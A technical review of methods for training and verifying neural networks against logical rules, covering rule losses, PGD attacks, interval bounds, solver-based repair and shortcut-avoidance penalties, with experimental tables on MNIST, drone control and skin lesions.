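Accuracy does not always fall this much. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues tested the rule that the correct digit must keep the highest score when pixels change by up to 0.2, averaging their results over five training runs. The network trained only on data had an accuracy of 97.6% and an average constraint security of 0%. Networks trained with seven different logics had accuracies between 96.1% and 97.7% and average constraint security between 67.7% and 94.7%. The smaller pixel changes may explain part of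 the smaller loss of accuracy. The rule also specifies the correct label, so it pushes the network in the same direction as the prediction loss, whereas standard robustness only requires the output to stay the same.

### Four rules for a gliding drone

The drone design in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) is a few centimetres across and modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. Such drones could one day carry weather or pollution sensors. A neural network steers the drone along a straight descending line by shifting its centre of mass. The network's inputs are two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the horizontal and vertical positions. Its output is a displacement between 0.181 and 0.193, and higher values make the drone pitch down. For training data, Kessler and colleagues simulated nine flights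 under a conventional controller and recorded 24 of its decisions in each, or 216 in all.

Flinkow and colleagues trained separate networks for four rules:

1. If the drone is far above the line, the output must be at least 0.187, so that the drone pitches down.
2. If it is close to the line and at a suitable pitch angle, the output must be between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. If it is just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the output must be at most 0.187, so that the drone pitches up.
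4. If it is close to the line, the output must not change by more than 0.3 times the change in the input.

The table gives the root mean square prediction error as a percentage of the range from 0.181 to 0.193. Only the second rule contains an "and" in its "then" part, so the fuzzy logics give different losses only for that rule.

| Rule | Training | Prediction error | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security |
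|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data only | 3.0% | 96.88% | 34.38% |
| 1 | DL2 | 5.5% | 100% | 98.44% |
| 1 | Fuzzy logic | 5.7% | 100% | 98.44% |
| 2 | Data only | 3.0% | 23.44% | 0% |
| 2 | DL2 | 8.6% | 100% | 95.31% |
| 2 | Four fuzzy logics | 9.0–9.4% | 100% | 82.81–85.94% |
| 3 | Data only | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | DL2 | 10.2% | 100% | 95.31% |
| 3 | Fuzzy logic | 9.7% | 100% | 92.19% |
| 4 | Data only | 3.0% | 57.81% | 0% |
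| 4 | DL2 | 15.4% | 100% | 71.88% |
| 4 | Fuzzy logic | 18.0% | 100% | 93.75% |

Every rule loss made violations much rarer but increased the prediction error, by a factor of 1.8 for the first rule and by as much as 6 for the fourth.

The prediction error matters because a useless controller can pass all four tests. A network that always outputs 0.187, the middle of the range, satisfies every rule for every input. If the correct outputs were spread evenly over the range, its prediction error would be about 29%. The networks trained on the fourth rule had errors of 15.4% and 18.0%, more than half that figure. Flinkow and colleagues did not report how well any of the retrained controllers flew the simulated drone, so the effect of the larger errors on flight is unknown.

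The percentages are also less precise than they look. All of them are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test set of only 64 points. Each test point would then count for 1.6 percentage points, and the second rule's 95.31% would mean 61 out of 64. If the test points are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 98%. The uncertainty is greater if they come from the same nine flights, because then they are not independent. The jump from 0% to 95% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 95.31% and 92.19% could be.

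The third rule's printed bounds are also inconsistent. The preprint defines "moving fast" as a forward velocity of at most −0.3 m/s, but lists forward velocities from 0.97 to 3.49 m/s. No input in that range meets the condition, so the rule as printed would hold automatically. However, the network trained on data alone scored 0%, so the experiment must have used other bounds or tested inputs outside the range. Until that is clear, the results for this rule provide little evidence about the drone.

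### Separating the search from the rule

In both experiments, the baseline network was trained without a rule loss or a search, so the results show the combined effect of adding both. The 2026 experiments of Flinkow and colleagues have the same kind of baseline. None of these studies compared training with the same rule loss on random points and on searched points, which would show what the search contributes.

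In the closest comparison, Casadio and colleagues varied the sampling but used the ordinary classification loss. As they had expected, augmentation with FGSM examples protected networks better than augmentation with random ones. But both kinds of augmentation left their small networks less robust than training without augmentation. On an 18-layer network, augmentation improved on the baseline, but less than adversarial training or the rule losses did. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the current network's weaknesses, whereas augmentation adds only two altered copies of each image, so the two methods differ in more than how they choose points.

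The baseline figures suggest where the search matters, since DL2's loss provides a training signal only at violations. On MNIST, about 14% of random points broke the rule for the network trained on data alone, while the search found a violation for more than 99% of images. For the drone's first rule, the figures were about 3% and 66%. In both cases, most random points would have provided no training signal at the start. For the second rule, 77% of random points were violations. Every random point violated the third rule, so a search could only have found larger violations at the start.

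The search accounts for most of the computation. With 20 steps from each of 30 random starting points, it needed up to 600 gradient computations per MNIST image before each weight update. For the drone, 50 steps from each of 80 points required up to 4,000. Training about fifteen networks took 26 hours and 37 minutes, partly on a fast graphics processor, even though the networks were small and there was very little drone data. Cordeiro and colleagues call translating a formula into a loss the weakest form of property-based training. They note that methods such as certified training give stronger guarantees but can express fewer kinds of property.

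### Regions that are not boxes

Many natural conditions relate one input to another. For example, the drone is at least 2 metres above its line when x + y ≥ 2, where x is its horizontal position and y its vertical position. The lower bound on y, 2 − x, depends on x, so the region is not a box. Kessler and colleagues had written their rules in this form. To get a box, Flinkow and colleagues replaced x in the bound with the horizontal position of a data point.

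The replacement is exact only if the search keeps the drone at that horizontal position, and the printed definitions do not require this. For a data point at x = 40, the condition becomes y ≥ −38. If the search can also move the drone to x = 1, where the line is at y = −1, the box includes the point (1, −38). The drone would then be 37 metres below the line, but the rule for "far above the line" would require it to pitch down.

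In principle, a gradient search can work in a region that is not a box, as long as it can find the nearest permitted point. This is easy for the condition x + y ≥ 2. The coordinates of (10, −11) add up to −1, which is 3 too low, so adding 1.5 to each gives the nearest permitted point, (11.5, −9.5). Combining such a condition with upper and lower bounds on every input takes more computation at each step, and Flinkow and colleagues' training software does not support it.

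The units of the inputs also affect the search. The drone's horizontal position covers about 41 metres, while its pitch rate varies by only 0.41. A search that moves every input by 0.1 per step would cross the range of pitch rates in about 4 steps but need more than 400 to cross the range of positions. Kessler and colleagues therefore rescaled all inputs to between 0 and 1 before searching.

Boxes fit language even less well. Networks represent a sentence as a vector, and a small box around that vector may contain no other real sentence, so training there protects the network against inputs that nobody can write. *ANTONIO* (2023), a tool for building language benchmarks, instead makes small changes to a sentence that preserve its meaning and draws a box around the resulting vectors. It can also rotate the box. If the vectors lie along the diagonal of a square, an upright box must cover the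 entire square, while a rotated one can be a thin strip. The smallest convex shape around the vectors would fit even better, but Flinkow and colleagues note that finding it would require a lot of computation.

*NLP Verification* (2024) found that training on changes that preserve meaning generally did better than standard robust training. In language, then, the result depends on the choice of region as well as on the search inside it.

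## Surviving an attack and being proved correct, 2020–2026

A gradient search can miss a violation even when it searches the right region. The largest rule loss it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum there. A proof needs an upper bound, which the rule loss cannot exceed anywhere in the region.

### One neuron, three answers

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, one hidden neuron and one output:

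h = max(0, 3x − 1.5)

y = h − x

A search for the largest output starts at x = 0.3. The neuron is 0 there, so y = −x, and the gradient leads the search down to x = 0, where it stops with an output of 0.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number with the range of values it can take. Here x lies between 0 and 1, so 3x − 1.5 lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and h lies between 0 and 1.5. Subtracting x, which is at least 0, gives an output of at most 1.5. This bound is too high because it combines the value of h at x = 1 with the value of −x at x = 0.

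An exact solver treats the neuron's two cases separately. If x is at most 0.5, the neuron is 0 and the output is at most 0. If x is larger, the output is 2x − 1.5, which reaches 0.5 at x = 1. The true maximum is therefore 0.5. The three methods give these answers for three possible rules:

| Rule | Search | Interval bound | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| y is at most 0.2 | no violation found | no proof | violated at x = 1 |
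| y is at most 1 | no violation found | no proof | holds |
| y is at most 2 | no violation found | holds | holds |

The search gives the same answer for a false rule as for two true ones.

Exact answers take a lot of computation, because k neurons of this kind can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases. Many solvers therefore compute quick bounds first and split the problem only where those bounds are inconclusive, a method called branch and bound. In the example, halving the range of x gives upper bounds of 0 for the lower half and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for the upper half, which is enough to prove the second rule.

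Even a proof applies only to the network given to the solver. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this network is a translated copy of the original, and that verification may assume exact real numbers while the running network uses rounded ones.

### Counterexamples from a solver

An exact solver can replace the gradient search during training. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, did this for monotonicity rules, such as "adding rooms to a house, with everything else unchanged, must not lower its predicted price". They translate the network into logical and linear conditions, so that z = max(0, y) becomes "if y > 0 then z = y" and "if y ≤ 0 then z = 0". The solver then finds a counterexample, which is a pair of inputs that breaks the rule, whenever one exists.

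Networks trained in the ordinary way often broke such rules. On a dataset of cars' fuel consumption, up to half of the data points had a counterexample. To correct this, Sivaraman and colleagues have the solver start from each training point and change only the features in the rule to find the worst violation in each direction. For a numerical prediction, they label the training point and its counterexamples with the average of the network's predictions for them. For a classification, they give the counterexamples the training point's label. They then retrain the network and repeat.

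Adversarial training reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62% on average, but usually not to zero. The solver searches only from training points, and retraining can create violations elsewhere. Prediction error fell on both regression datasets. With a rule about crime rates, the mean squared error for Boston house prices fell from 14.37 ± 2.4 to 11.66 ± 2.89, though these ranges overlap.

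To guarantee the rule, Sivaraman and colleagues also change how the network makes predictions. Suppose it predicts prices of 210, 200 and 190 for houses with two, three and four rooms. Their "upper envelope" replaces each prediction with the highest one for any otherwise identical house with the same number of rooms or fewer, which gives 210 for all three. This value never falls as rooms are added, because the set of houses to compare only grows. The guarantee holds for any network, but every prediction needs a call to the solver. On the car data, this added a few seconds, while finding the worst pair of inputs in the whole input space took 48 minutes.

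### When repair ends

Another way to obtain a guarantee is to alternate between the solver and retraining until the solver finds no more violations. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analysed this loop:

1. The solver finds the input that violates the rule most.
2. Training minimises the ordinary loss, or another measure of performance, subject to the rule holding at every counterexample found so far.
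3. The loop returns to step 1 and ends when the solver finds no violation.

Adversarial training usually discards its counterexamples after each update, but this loop keeps them all as constraints. If it ends, the rule holds throughout the region. Boetius and colleagues asked whether it must end:

| Model and rule | Guaranteed to end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, linear rule | yes |
| Single neuron, linear rule on a box | yes |
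| Neural network, bounded region | unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded region | no |
| Any model, if the solver may return any counterexample instead of the worst | no |

A linear model's worst input is always one of the region's finitely many corners, but a neural network's can be anywhere in the region and can move after each update. The most important case in practice, a network with a rule for a bounded region, therefore remains open.

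Their example for the last row has a single weight θ. The rule is that θ − x must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and training keeps θ as close to 0 as possible. If the solver returns the worst input, x = 1, training sets θ to 1 and the loop ends. A solver that stops at the first counterexample could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each time, training raises θ just enough to satisfy the newest constraint, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

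Boetius and colleagues did not see this problem in their experiments. On image and aircraft-control networks, a solver that stopped at the first counterexample often needed more rounds of repair but usually less time overall. On MNIST, searching with PGD first and using the solver only when PGD found nothing more was faster still. PGD was about ten times as fast as the solver and sometimes found larger violations. But the solver often found more counterexamples after PGD had run out, so repair took several more rounds.

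### Training on the upper bound

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss instead of the loss at a point that PGD has found:

loss at PGD's point ≤ true worst loss ≤ interval loss

For a classifier, the interval loss comes from the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each other class. If all of these leads are positive, no input in the region can change the predicted class.

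The one-neuron example shows why this can reduce accuracy. Suppose the output must not exceed 0.5, and training can change only the neuron's weight w, which is currently 3. The network already obeys this rule, but its interval bound is w − 1.5 = 1.5. Training therefore lowers w to 2, where the bound is 0.5. The true maximum is then 0, so the network has lost part of its output range only so that the rule can be proved. At w = 1.5, the interval bound is exact, but the neuron outputs 0 throughout the region.

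Networks with certified training generally perform far worse on unaltered data than conventionally trained ones, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Methods that bound the outputs with linear functions are usually tighter than IBP but less general, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness. Yet training on these tighter bounds gives worse results than training with IBP, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. One explanation is that the tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change, which makes them harder to minimise. Another is that IBP training produces networks for which interval bounds are fairly tight, as happened to the neuron above.

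Recent methods reduce the loss of accuracy by combining both bounds. The MTL-IBP method uses a weighted average:

α · interval loss + (1 − α) · loss at PGD's point

SABR, another such method, computes interval bounds only for a smaller box around a point found by PGD. Neither loss is a true upper bound on the worst case, so a solver must provide the proof after training. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which the network provably satisfies the rule that the correct class must keep the highest score.

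Kaulen and colleagues objected to reporting a single setting for each method, because a different α gives a different balance between ordinary and certified accuracy. They tuned several methods across the range of useful trade-offs and often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures. Recent progress turned out to be smaller than earlier papers had claimed, especially for large perturbations. SABR was generally best when high ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

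Melis and colleagues keep the interval loss but replace the PGD term with the teacher-matching term from Goldblum and colleagues' robust distillation. Under the same conditions, certified accuracy was up to 5.40 percentage points higher than with a method that makes the student imitate the teacher's internal features.

All of these methods address the rule that an image must keep its correct class within a small box. Interval arithmetic could also bound a rule loss that combines outputs through sums, minimums and maximums, since it can bound each of these operations. But it works poorly for rules that compare two runs of a network. Suppose a network always gives "A contradicts B" and "B contradicts A" the same probability, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8 across the region. Separate intervals for the two runs allow a difference of up to 0.6, so they cannot prove the symmetry.

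### Building the rule into the network

A network's final layer can enforce some rules without a search for violations or a separate proof for each network. For example, to enforce the rule that every cat is an animal, the layer can replace the "animal" score with the larger of the "cat" and "animal" scores. The "animal" score then can't be lower than the "cat" score, whatever the input or the weights.

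Flinkow and colleagues list several systems that add a layer of this kind, including CCN+ (2024) and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer (2022). Two newer ones, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (2024) and the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer (2025), also accept non-convex constraints. A constraint is convex if every point on the line between any two permitted outputs is also permitted. "Between 0.184 and 0.19" is convex, but "below 0.184 or above 0.19" is not, because it has a gap.

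Such a layer guarantees a relation between a network's outputs for the same input, but not that the outputs are correct. If the network classifies a car as a cat, the layer ensures that the car is also classified as an animal. The layer also can't enforce the rule that a new image must keep its correct class, because it has no access to that class.

Building a rule into the whole architecture can limit what a network learns, but it does not always increase the error. Sivaraman and colleagues compared their method with deep lattice networks, which are monotonic by design. On the car data, with a rule about weight, the lattice network had a mean squared error of 16.77, compared with 9.33 for an ordinary network and 8.92 for their method with the envelope. On the Boston data, with the crime rule, the lattice network's error was 12.06, which was lower than the ordinary network's 14.37 and close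 to the 11.07 for their method.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

A rule loss alone gives no guarantee, but it works with any architecture and many kinds of formula. Flinkow and colleagues wanted a loss that produces networks a solver can later prove correct. In their Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), lower values mean "more true":

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| not a | −a |
| if a then b | b − a |
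| a and b | (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) |
| a or b | −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) |

The implication resembles the hinge loss without its cut-off at zero, so a satisfied rule still has a gradient. The operations for "and" and "or", known as log-sum-exp, are smooth versions of the maximum and minimum, and the hardness p controls how close they are. For example, if a = −1 (true) and b = 0.5 (false), "a and b" is 0.70 for p = 1 and 0.5001 for p = 5, while the maximum is 0.5. The violated statement b receives about 82% of the gradient for p = 1 and more than 99.9% for p = 5, and a receives the rest.

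QLL keeps many laws of ordinary logic. The order and grouping of statements joined by "and" do not matter, a double negation cancels out, and "if a then b" has the same value as "if not b then not a". But QLL lacks idempotence, one of the three properties that Varnai and Dimarogonas showed to be incompatible, so the value of "A and A" is higher than that of A by (log 2)/p, which is 0.69 for p = 1 and 0.14 for p = 5. "And" also doesn't always distribute over "or". The name comes from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In linear logic, statements are resources that an argument cannot freely copy or discard, so "A and A" need not mean the same as A.

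Without idempotence, "and" is stricter than the rule itself. Two statements with losses of −0.1 are both true, but with p = 5 their conjunction has a loss of about 0.04 and counts as false. Training therefore pushes each statement past the point where it becomes true. For "or", the error goes in the other direction. Two false statements with losses of 0.1 combine to about −0.04, so a formula with "or" can appear true when it is false.

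Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, consider DL2's guarantee of little use because it applies only to a loss of exactly zero, which training never reaches in practice. They prove that a QLL loss corresponds to a degree of truth, e^(−loss), within a formal proof system. The theorem covers only formulas without "for every", so it does not show that a low training loss makes a rule hold throughout a region. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound linking the training loss to whether the rule holds there.

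### Two attacks and a solver

Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with QLL, DL2, the operations of Varnai and Dimarogonas (called STL) and, for some rules, four fuzzy logics. They measured constraint security with two PGD attacks, one that tries to increase the loss used in training and one that always tries to increase the QLL loss. They then ran Marabou, an exact solver, on a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The table shows averages over five training runs for classification robustness on MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.2 and standard deviations after ±.

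| Training | Accuracy | Security, own attack | Security, QLL attack | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 26.4% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6% | 92.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Yager | 97.5% | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
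| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0 ± 23.2% | 30.0% |

The second attack explains the strange Gödel result at the start of this report. An attack that climbs the Gödel loss found a violation for only about 5% of images, but one that climbs the QLL loss found a violation for 99.7% of images on the same networks. Training with the fuzzy losses had produced networks that attacks using the same losses could not break, but these networks were hardly more robust than the one trained on data alone. QLL had the lowest constraint security of the seven logics when each was tested with its own attack, but it was by far the best when checked with the solver.

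QLL's standard deviation of 23.2 points probably reflects the solver's time limit more than differences between the networks. The undecided share varied even more, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points, while security under the QLL attack varied by only 4.0. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, the solver left only 0.8% of cases undecided and verified 88.2 ± 2.7%. The DL2 networks did differ, with a verified share of 38.6 ± 40.9% at 0.1. At 0.2, their standard deviation is twice the average, as happens when one run does fairly well and the others score near zero.

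The loss that QLL gives for this rule is also less new than it seems. As Flinkow and colleagues write the rule, the score y_c of the correct class must be at least as high as the score yᵢ of every class i, including itself. Joining these comparisons with "and" gives:

(1/p) · log Σᵢ e^(p(yᵢ − y_c))

For p = 1, this is exactly the cross-entropy loss. The experiment used p = 5, which is the same as multiplying the scores by five, computing the cross-entropy and dividing the result by five. Training with QLL on this rule is therefore close to standard adversarial training plus the ordinary loss on clean images. The experiment included no such baseline, so it shows that QLL beats other logics but not that it improves on standard adversarial training.

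Four other rules test whether the advantage extends further. The clothing/footwear rule requires a garment's correct class to outscore every kind of footwear, and vice versa, under pixel changes of up to 0.1. Strong classification robustness requires only that the correct class's score reach a fixed threshold. The dice networks predict which numbers are showing in photographs of a die with three visible faces. Opposite faces can't both be visible, so one rule forbids predicting both, and a stricter one requires predicting exactly one from each opposite pair. The table gives the verified share, using the best hardness where Flinkow and colleagues tried several.

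| Rule and dataset | Data only | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.2 ± 9.6% |
| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 19.0 ± 0.0% | 31.0 ± 19.0% | 28.4 ± 16.0% | 97.4 ± 2.5% |
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | 2.0 ± 1.9% | 24.2 ± 10.3% | 93.4 ± 9.4% | 93.4 ± 9.4% |
| Not both opposite faces, dice | 12.4 ± 12.1% | 13.5 ± 16.2% | 82.4 ± 18.9% | 82.9 ± 7.2% |
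| Exactly one opposite face, dice | 6.2 ± 6.2% | 3.2 ± 3.0% | 10.6 ± 9.1% | 14.7 ± 10.3% |

The clothing/footwear result is the strongest, though the preprint gives its standard deviation as 2.5 in one place and 2.7 in another. QLL's best figure comes from p = 1, and DL2 has no such setting to tune, but even the worst of the four values of p reached 87.2%. The solver left 36.6% of the DL2 cases undecided, so more time might have raised DL2's share, but it could not have closed the gap because the QLL attack found actual violations in 38.2% of DL2's test cases. DL2's own attack had found almost none, giving a constraint security of 99.8%. With QLL, accuracy was three percentage points lower, falling from 87.4% to 84.4%.

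QLL and STL tie on strong classification robustness because the rule is a single comparison without "and" or "or". DL2 uses the same loss for the comparison but cuts it off at zero, so the difference between 24.2% and 93.4% suggests how much the cut-off matters. The rule is weak because the ten scores are not probabilities, so a network could satisfy it just by raising them all above the threshold.

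On the weaker dice rule, QLL and STL are again practically equal. The networks trained with Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic had the same accuracy and verified share, including standard deviations, as those trained on data alone, which suggests that these two losses never changed the weights. On the stricter rule, the four fuzzy logics had constraint security of 86–92% under their own attacks and 25–34% under the QLL attack, and their verified share was only 3–6%. QLL leads STL on this rule by about three of the 68 test photographs, too few to show a difference between the two logics.

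These networks are all small, each with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels, and the dice networks learned from only 272 photographs. Verification still took almost nine days, more than twice as long as training. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative and kept the networks small so the solver could handle them.

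## Constraints on a model's reasons, 2017–2025

A network can satisfy every rule about its outputs and still rely on the wrong part of the input. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023; not the group behind the 2018 distillation method) cite networks that used hospital tags on chest X-rays to help diagnose pneumonia. Such a tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A network that relies on it does poorly on X-rays from other hospitals.

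The rule "the tag must not affect the diagnosis" requires the network to give the same output for any two images that differ only in the tag. This resembles standard robustness, except that only the tag may change and the change may be large. To use the rule in training, someone has to supply a mask for each image that marks irrelevant pixels with 1 and all others with 0.

### Penalising the gradient on irrelevant features

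Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, treat the gradient of a prediction with respect to the input as an explanation of that prediction. A large gradient on a pixel means that a small change there would alter the output. They therefore penalise the gradient on masked features:

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Σ_d m_d · (∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

Here m_d is the mask for feature d, and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The last term, weight decay, keeps the weights θ small.

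They tested the method on Decoy MNIST, in which every image has a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 96% accuracy on normal MNIST but only 55% on the decoy test set. With the squares masked, accuracy returned to the normal level. In another test, they attached measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours. Removing the flower measurements from the test set lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but hardly changed the accuracy of networks trained with the penalty.

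On artificial images that two rules could classify equally well, the network always learned the same rule when trained without masks. Adding masks to 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, made it learn the other rule, as long as every training batch included some of the masked images.

Ross and colleagues considered changing the irrelevant features instead, but this requires someone to define suitable changes for each kind of data. They also decided against deleting the features, because masks made by people can be imprecise.

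### Why a zero gradient is not enough

Suppose x₁ describes a skin lesion, x₂ is the brightness of an irrelevant patch on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network computes:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3 · max(0, x₂ − 0.2)

For a training image with x₂ = 0.1, the derivative with respect to x₂ is 0, so the penalty is also 0. But raising x₂ to 1 adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the output. Weight decay can help by shrinking the factor of 3, but it also shrinks the weights the network needs for the lesion.

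The penalty also has a blind spot at the decision boundary. Ross and colleagues sum the log probabilities over all classes because this gave slightly more stable results. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the derivative of the sum is:

(1 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)) · ∂p/∂x_d

At p = 0.5 this is 0, however strongly the irrelevant feature affects p.

Heo and colleagues analyse what happens away from the training points, using Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions to data. They consider one relevant and one irrelevant feature. They argue that even if the slope along the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the output still changes elsewhere, by an amount that shrinks only as the whole function becomes smoother. Training on perturbed inputs gives a different bound:

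change in output ≤ 2 · C · s · δ_max · f_max

The factor s is small for smooth functions, δ_max is the largest change in the irrelevant feature, and f_max is the largest output. C is the greatest distance along the irrelevant feature from any input to the nearest one on which training has achieved a low loss. A thorough search makes C small, so the bound can shrink without extra smoothing.

This explains why the methods differ but doesn't guarantee that a real network will behave this way. The proof of the first result assumes changes much smaller than the distance to any training point, and nobody knows C before training. But a small experiment with a neural network showed the same pattern. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant feature at the training points but curved between them. Training on perturbations produced a nearly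 straight boundary.

### Searching over the irrelevant features

Heo and colleagues multiply each perturbation ε by the mask m, so that only irrelevant features can change:

minimise over θ: the sum over data (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + λ · max over |εᵢ| ≤ κ of L(f(x + m·ε), y) ]

Here L is the classification loss. Heo and colleagues try approximating the maximum with PGD, bounding it with interval arithmetic, and replacing it with an average over random noise. In the patch example, PGD must start above x₂ = 0.2 to reach the worst case at x₂ = 1, while interval arithmetic finds the full increase of 2.4 without a search.

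They used three main datasets, each with a known shortcut:

- **Decoy MNIST.** This is a harder version in which a coloured decoy fills half of the image. On an earlier version, all the methods had done equally well.
- **Plant leaves.** The network must recognise diseased leaves without using the background. In the test images, a uniform average colour replaces the background.
- **Skin lesions.** The network must recognise cancer. Half of the non-cancerous images contain a colourful patch, and no cancerous image does.

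The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group, over three runs. The groups are the classes or, for skin lesions, combinations of class and patch. CDEP is another penalty method, which uses a different kind of explanation.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1% / 10.5% | 71.3% / 54.8% | 77.3% / 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% / 46.2% | 72.4% / 68.2% | 76.4% / 60.2% |
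| CDEP | 14.5% / 10.0% | 67.9% / 54.2% | 73.4% / 60.9% |
| Random noise | 29.5% / 19.5% | 76.3% / 64.5% | 77.1% / 55.2% |
| PGD | 67.6% / 51.4% | 79.8% / 78.5% | 78.7% / 64.4% |
| Interval bound | 68.1% / 47.6% | 76.6% / 73.8% | 75.1% / 64.2% |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 96.9% / 95.8% | 79.4% / 76.7% | 79.6% / 67.5% |
| Interval bound and gradient penalty | 96.9% / 95.0% | 81.7% / 80.1% | 78.4% / 65.2% |

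PGD clearly beat the gradient penalty on plant leaves, by 10.3 percentage points on the worst group. Its 4.2-point lead on skin lesions is within the variation between runs, and the penalty had the higher average accuracy on Decoy MNIST. CDEP may be at a disadvantage here because its developers had used a larger, pretrained network.

Comparing PGD with random noise helps separate the effect of the search from that of the loss, which most studies of logical rules do not do. Both methods perturb the same features and use the same classification loss. PGD's worst-group accuracy was higher by 31.9 points on Decoy MNIST, 14.0 on plant leaves and 9.2 on skin lesions. The comparison is close but not exact, because the noise was Gaussian and was not drawn from the same box as the PGD perturbations.

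### Why the two methods work well together

On Decoy MNIST, neither the penalty nor the interval bound alone exceeded 52% accuracy on the worst group, but together they reached about 95%. The gradients may explain the difference. With the penalty alone, the median gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had made the network insensitive to both. With the interval bound alone, the gradient on the decoy was 6.7, about a twentieth of the gradient on the digit, so the network used the digit but still used the decoy to some extent.

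Heo and colleagues attribute this remaining dependence to the large number of irrelevant pixels. They illustrate the problem with a linear model that has D irrelevant features, each equal to the correct answer, and one relevant feature with noise variance 1/K. If training adds noise with variance 1 to the irrelevant features, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(D + K) and each irrelevant one gets 1/(D + K). For K = 10, the relevant weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but only 0.09 with 100. The added noise averages out over many irrelevant features, so the model can still use them.

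This calculation does not apply to an exact worst-case search. Shifting every irrelevant feature by κ in the same direction moves the output by κ times the sum of their weights, so the effects do not average out. But in a deep network, PGD may miss the worst case.

On plant leaves, adding the penalty to PGD slightly lowered both scores, although Heo and colleagues write that the combined methods did better than their component methods on every dataset. The combination also takes more computation. On skin lesions, training with it took 7.0 times as long as training with labels only, compared with 4.9 times for PGD alone, 2.3 for the penalty alone and 2.2 for the interval bound.

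### Did the networks stop using the patch?

Worst-group accuracy tests the rule only indirectly. Heo and colleagues tested it more directly by replacing the patch in non-cancerous images with the image's average colour, which would not change the answers of a network that ignored the patch. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with PGD and from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with the interval bound. It was 82.5% for networks trained with both the interval bound and the gradient penalty. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 9.5 to 17.0 points, but all three kinds of network still relied on the patch.

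Removing a shortcut can also make other errors more common. Trained with labels only, the network recognised 79.6% of cancerous lesions but correctly classified only 55.9% of non-cancerous lesions without a patch. PGD with the penalty raised accuracy on these non-cancerous lesions to 69.6% but lowered it on cancerous ones to 70.4%. Accuracy became more even because the network relied less on the patch, but a doctor might not accept the extra missed cancers.

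Results were better in a test on photographs of six kinds of animal. Noise in the irrelevant regions lowered a network's accuracy by 8.9 points when it was trained only on labels, 6.1 when trained with the penalty, 3.6 with PGD and 0.8 with both.

### Penalising the largest gradient in a region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, apply the search to the gradient penalty itself. Their method, R4, penalises the largest masked gradient within a region:

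L(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m · ∇f(x + m·ξ)‖

If the masked gradient is at most δ throughout the region, changing the irrelevant features by a distance r changes the output by at most δ · r. In the patch example, the gradient is 0 at the training image but 3 once x₂ exceeds 0.2, so the largest gradient reveals the problem that the original penalty misses. Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum with random samples, a gradient search or a certified upper bound.

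They report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods and say that masks on 20% of the training examples are enough. They criticise Heo and colleagues for limiting the change in the output but controlling the change in the gradient only through a penalty at single points. In principle, though, a function whose output is constant throughout the region also has zero gradient there. R4's advantage must therefore come from the approximate methods used in real training.

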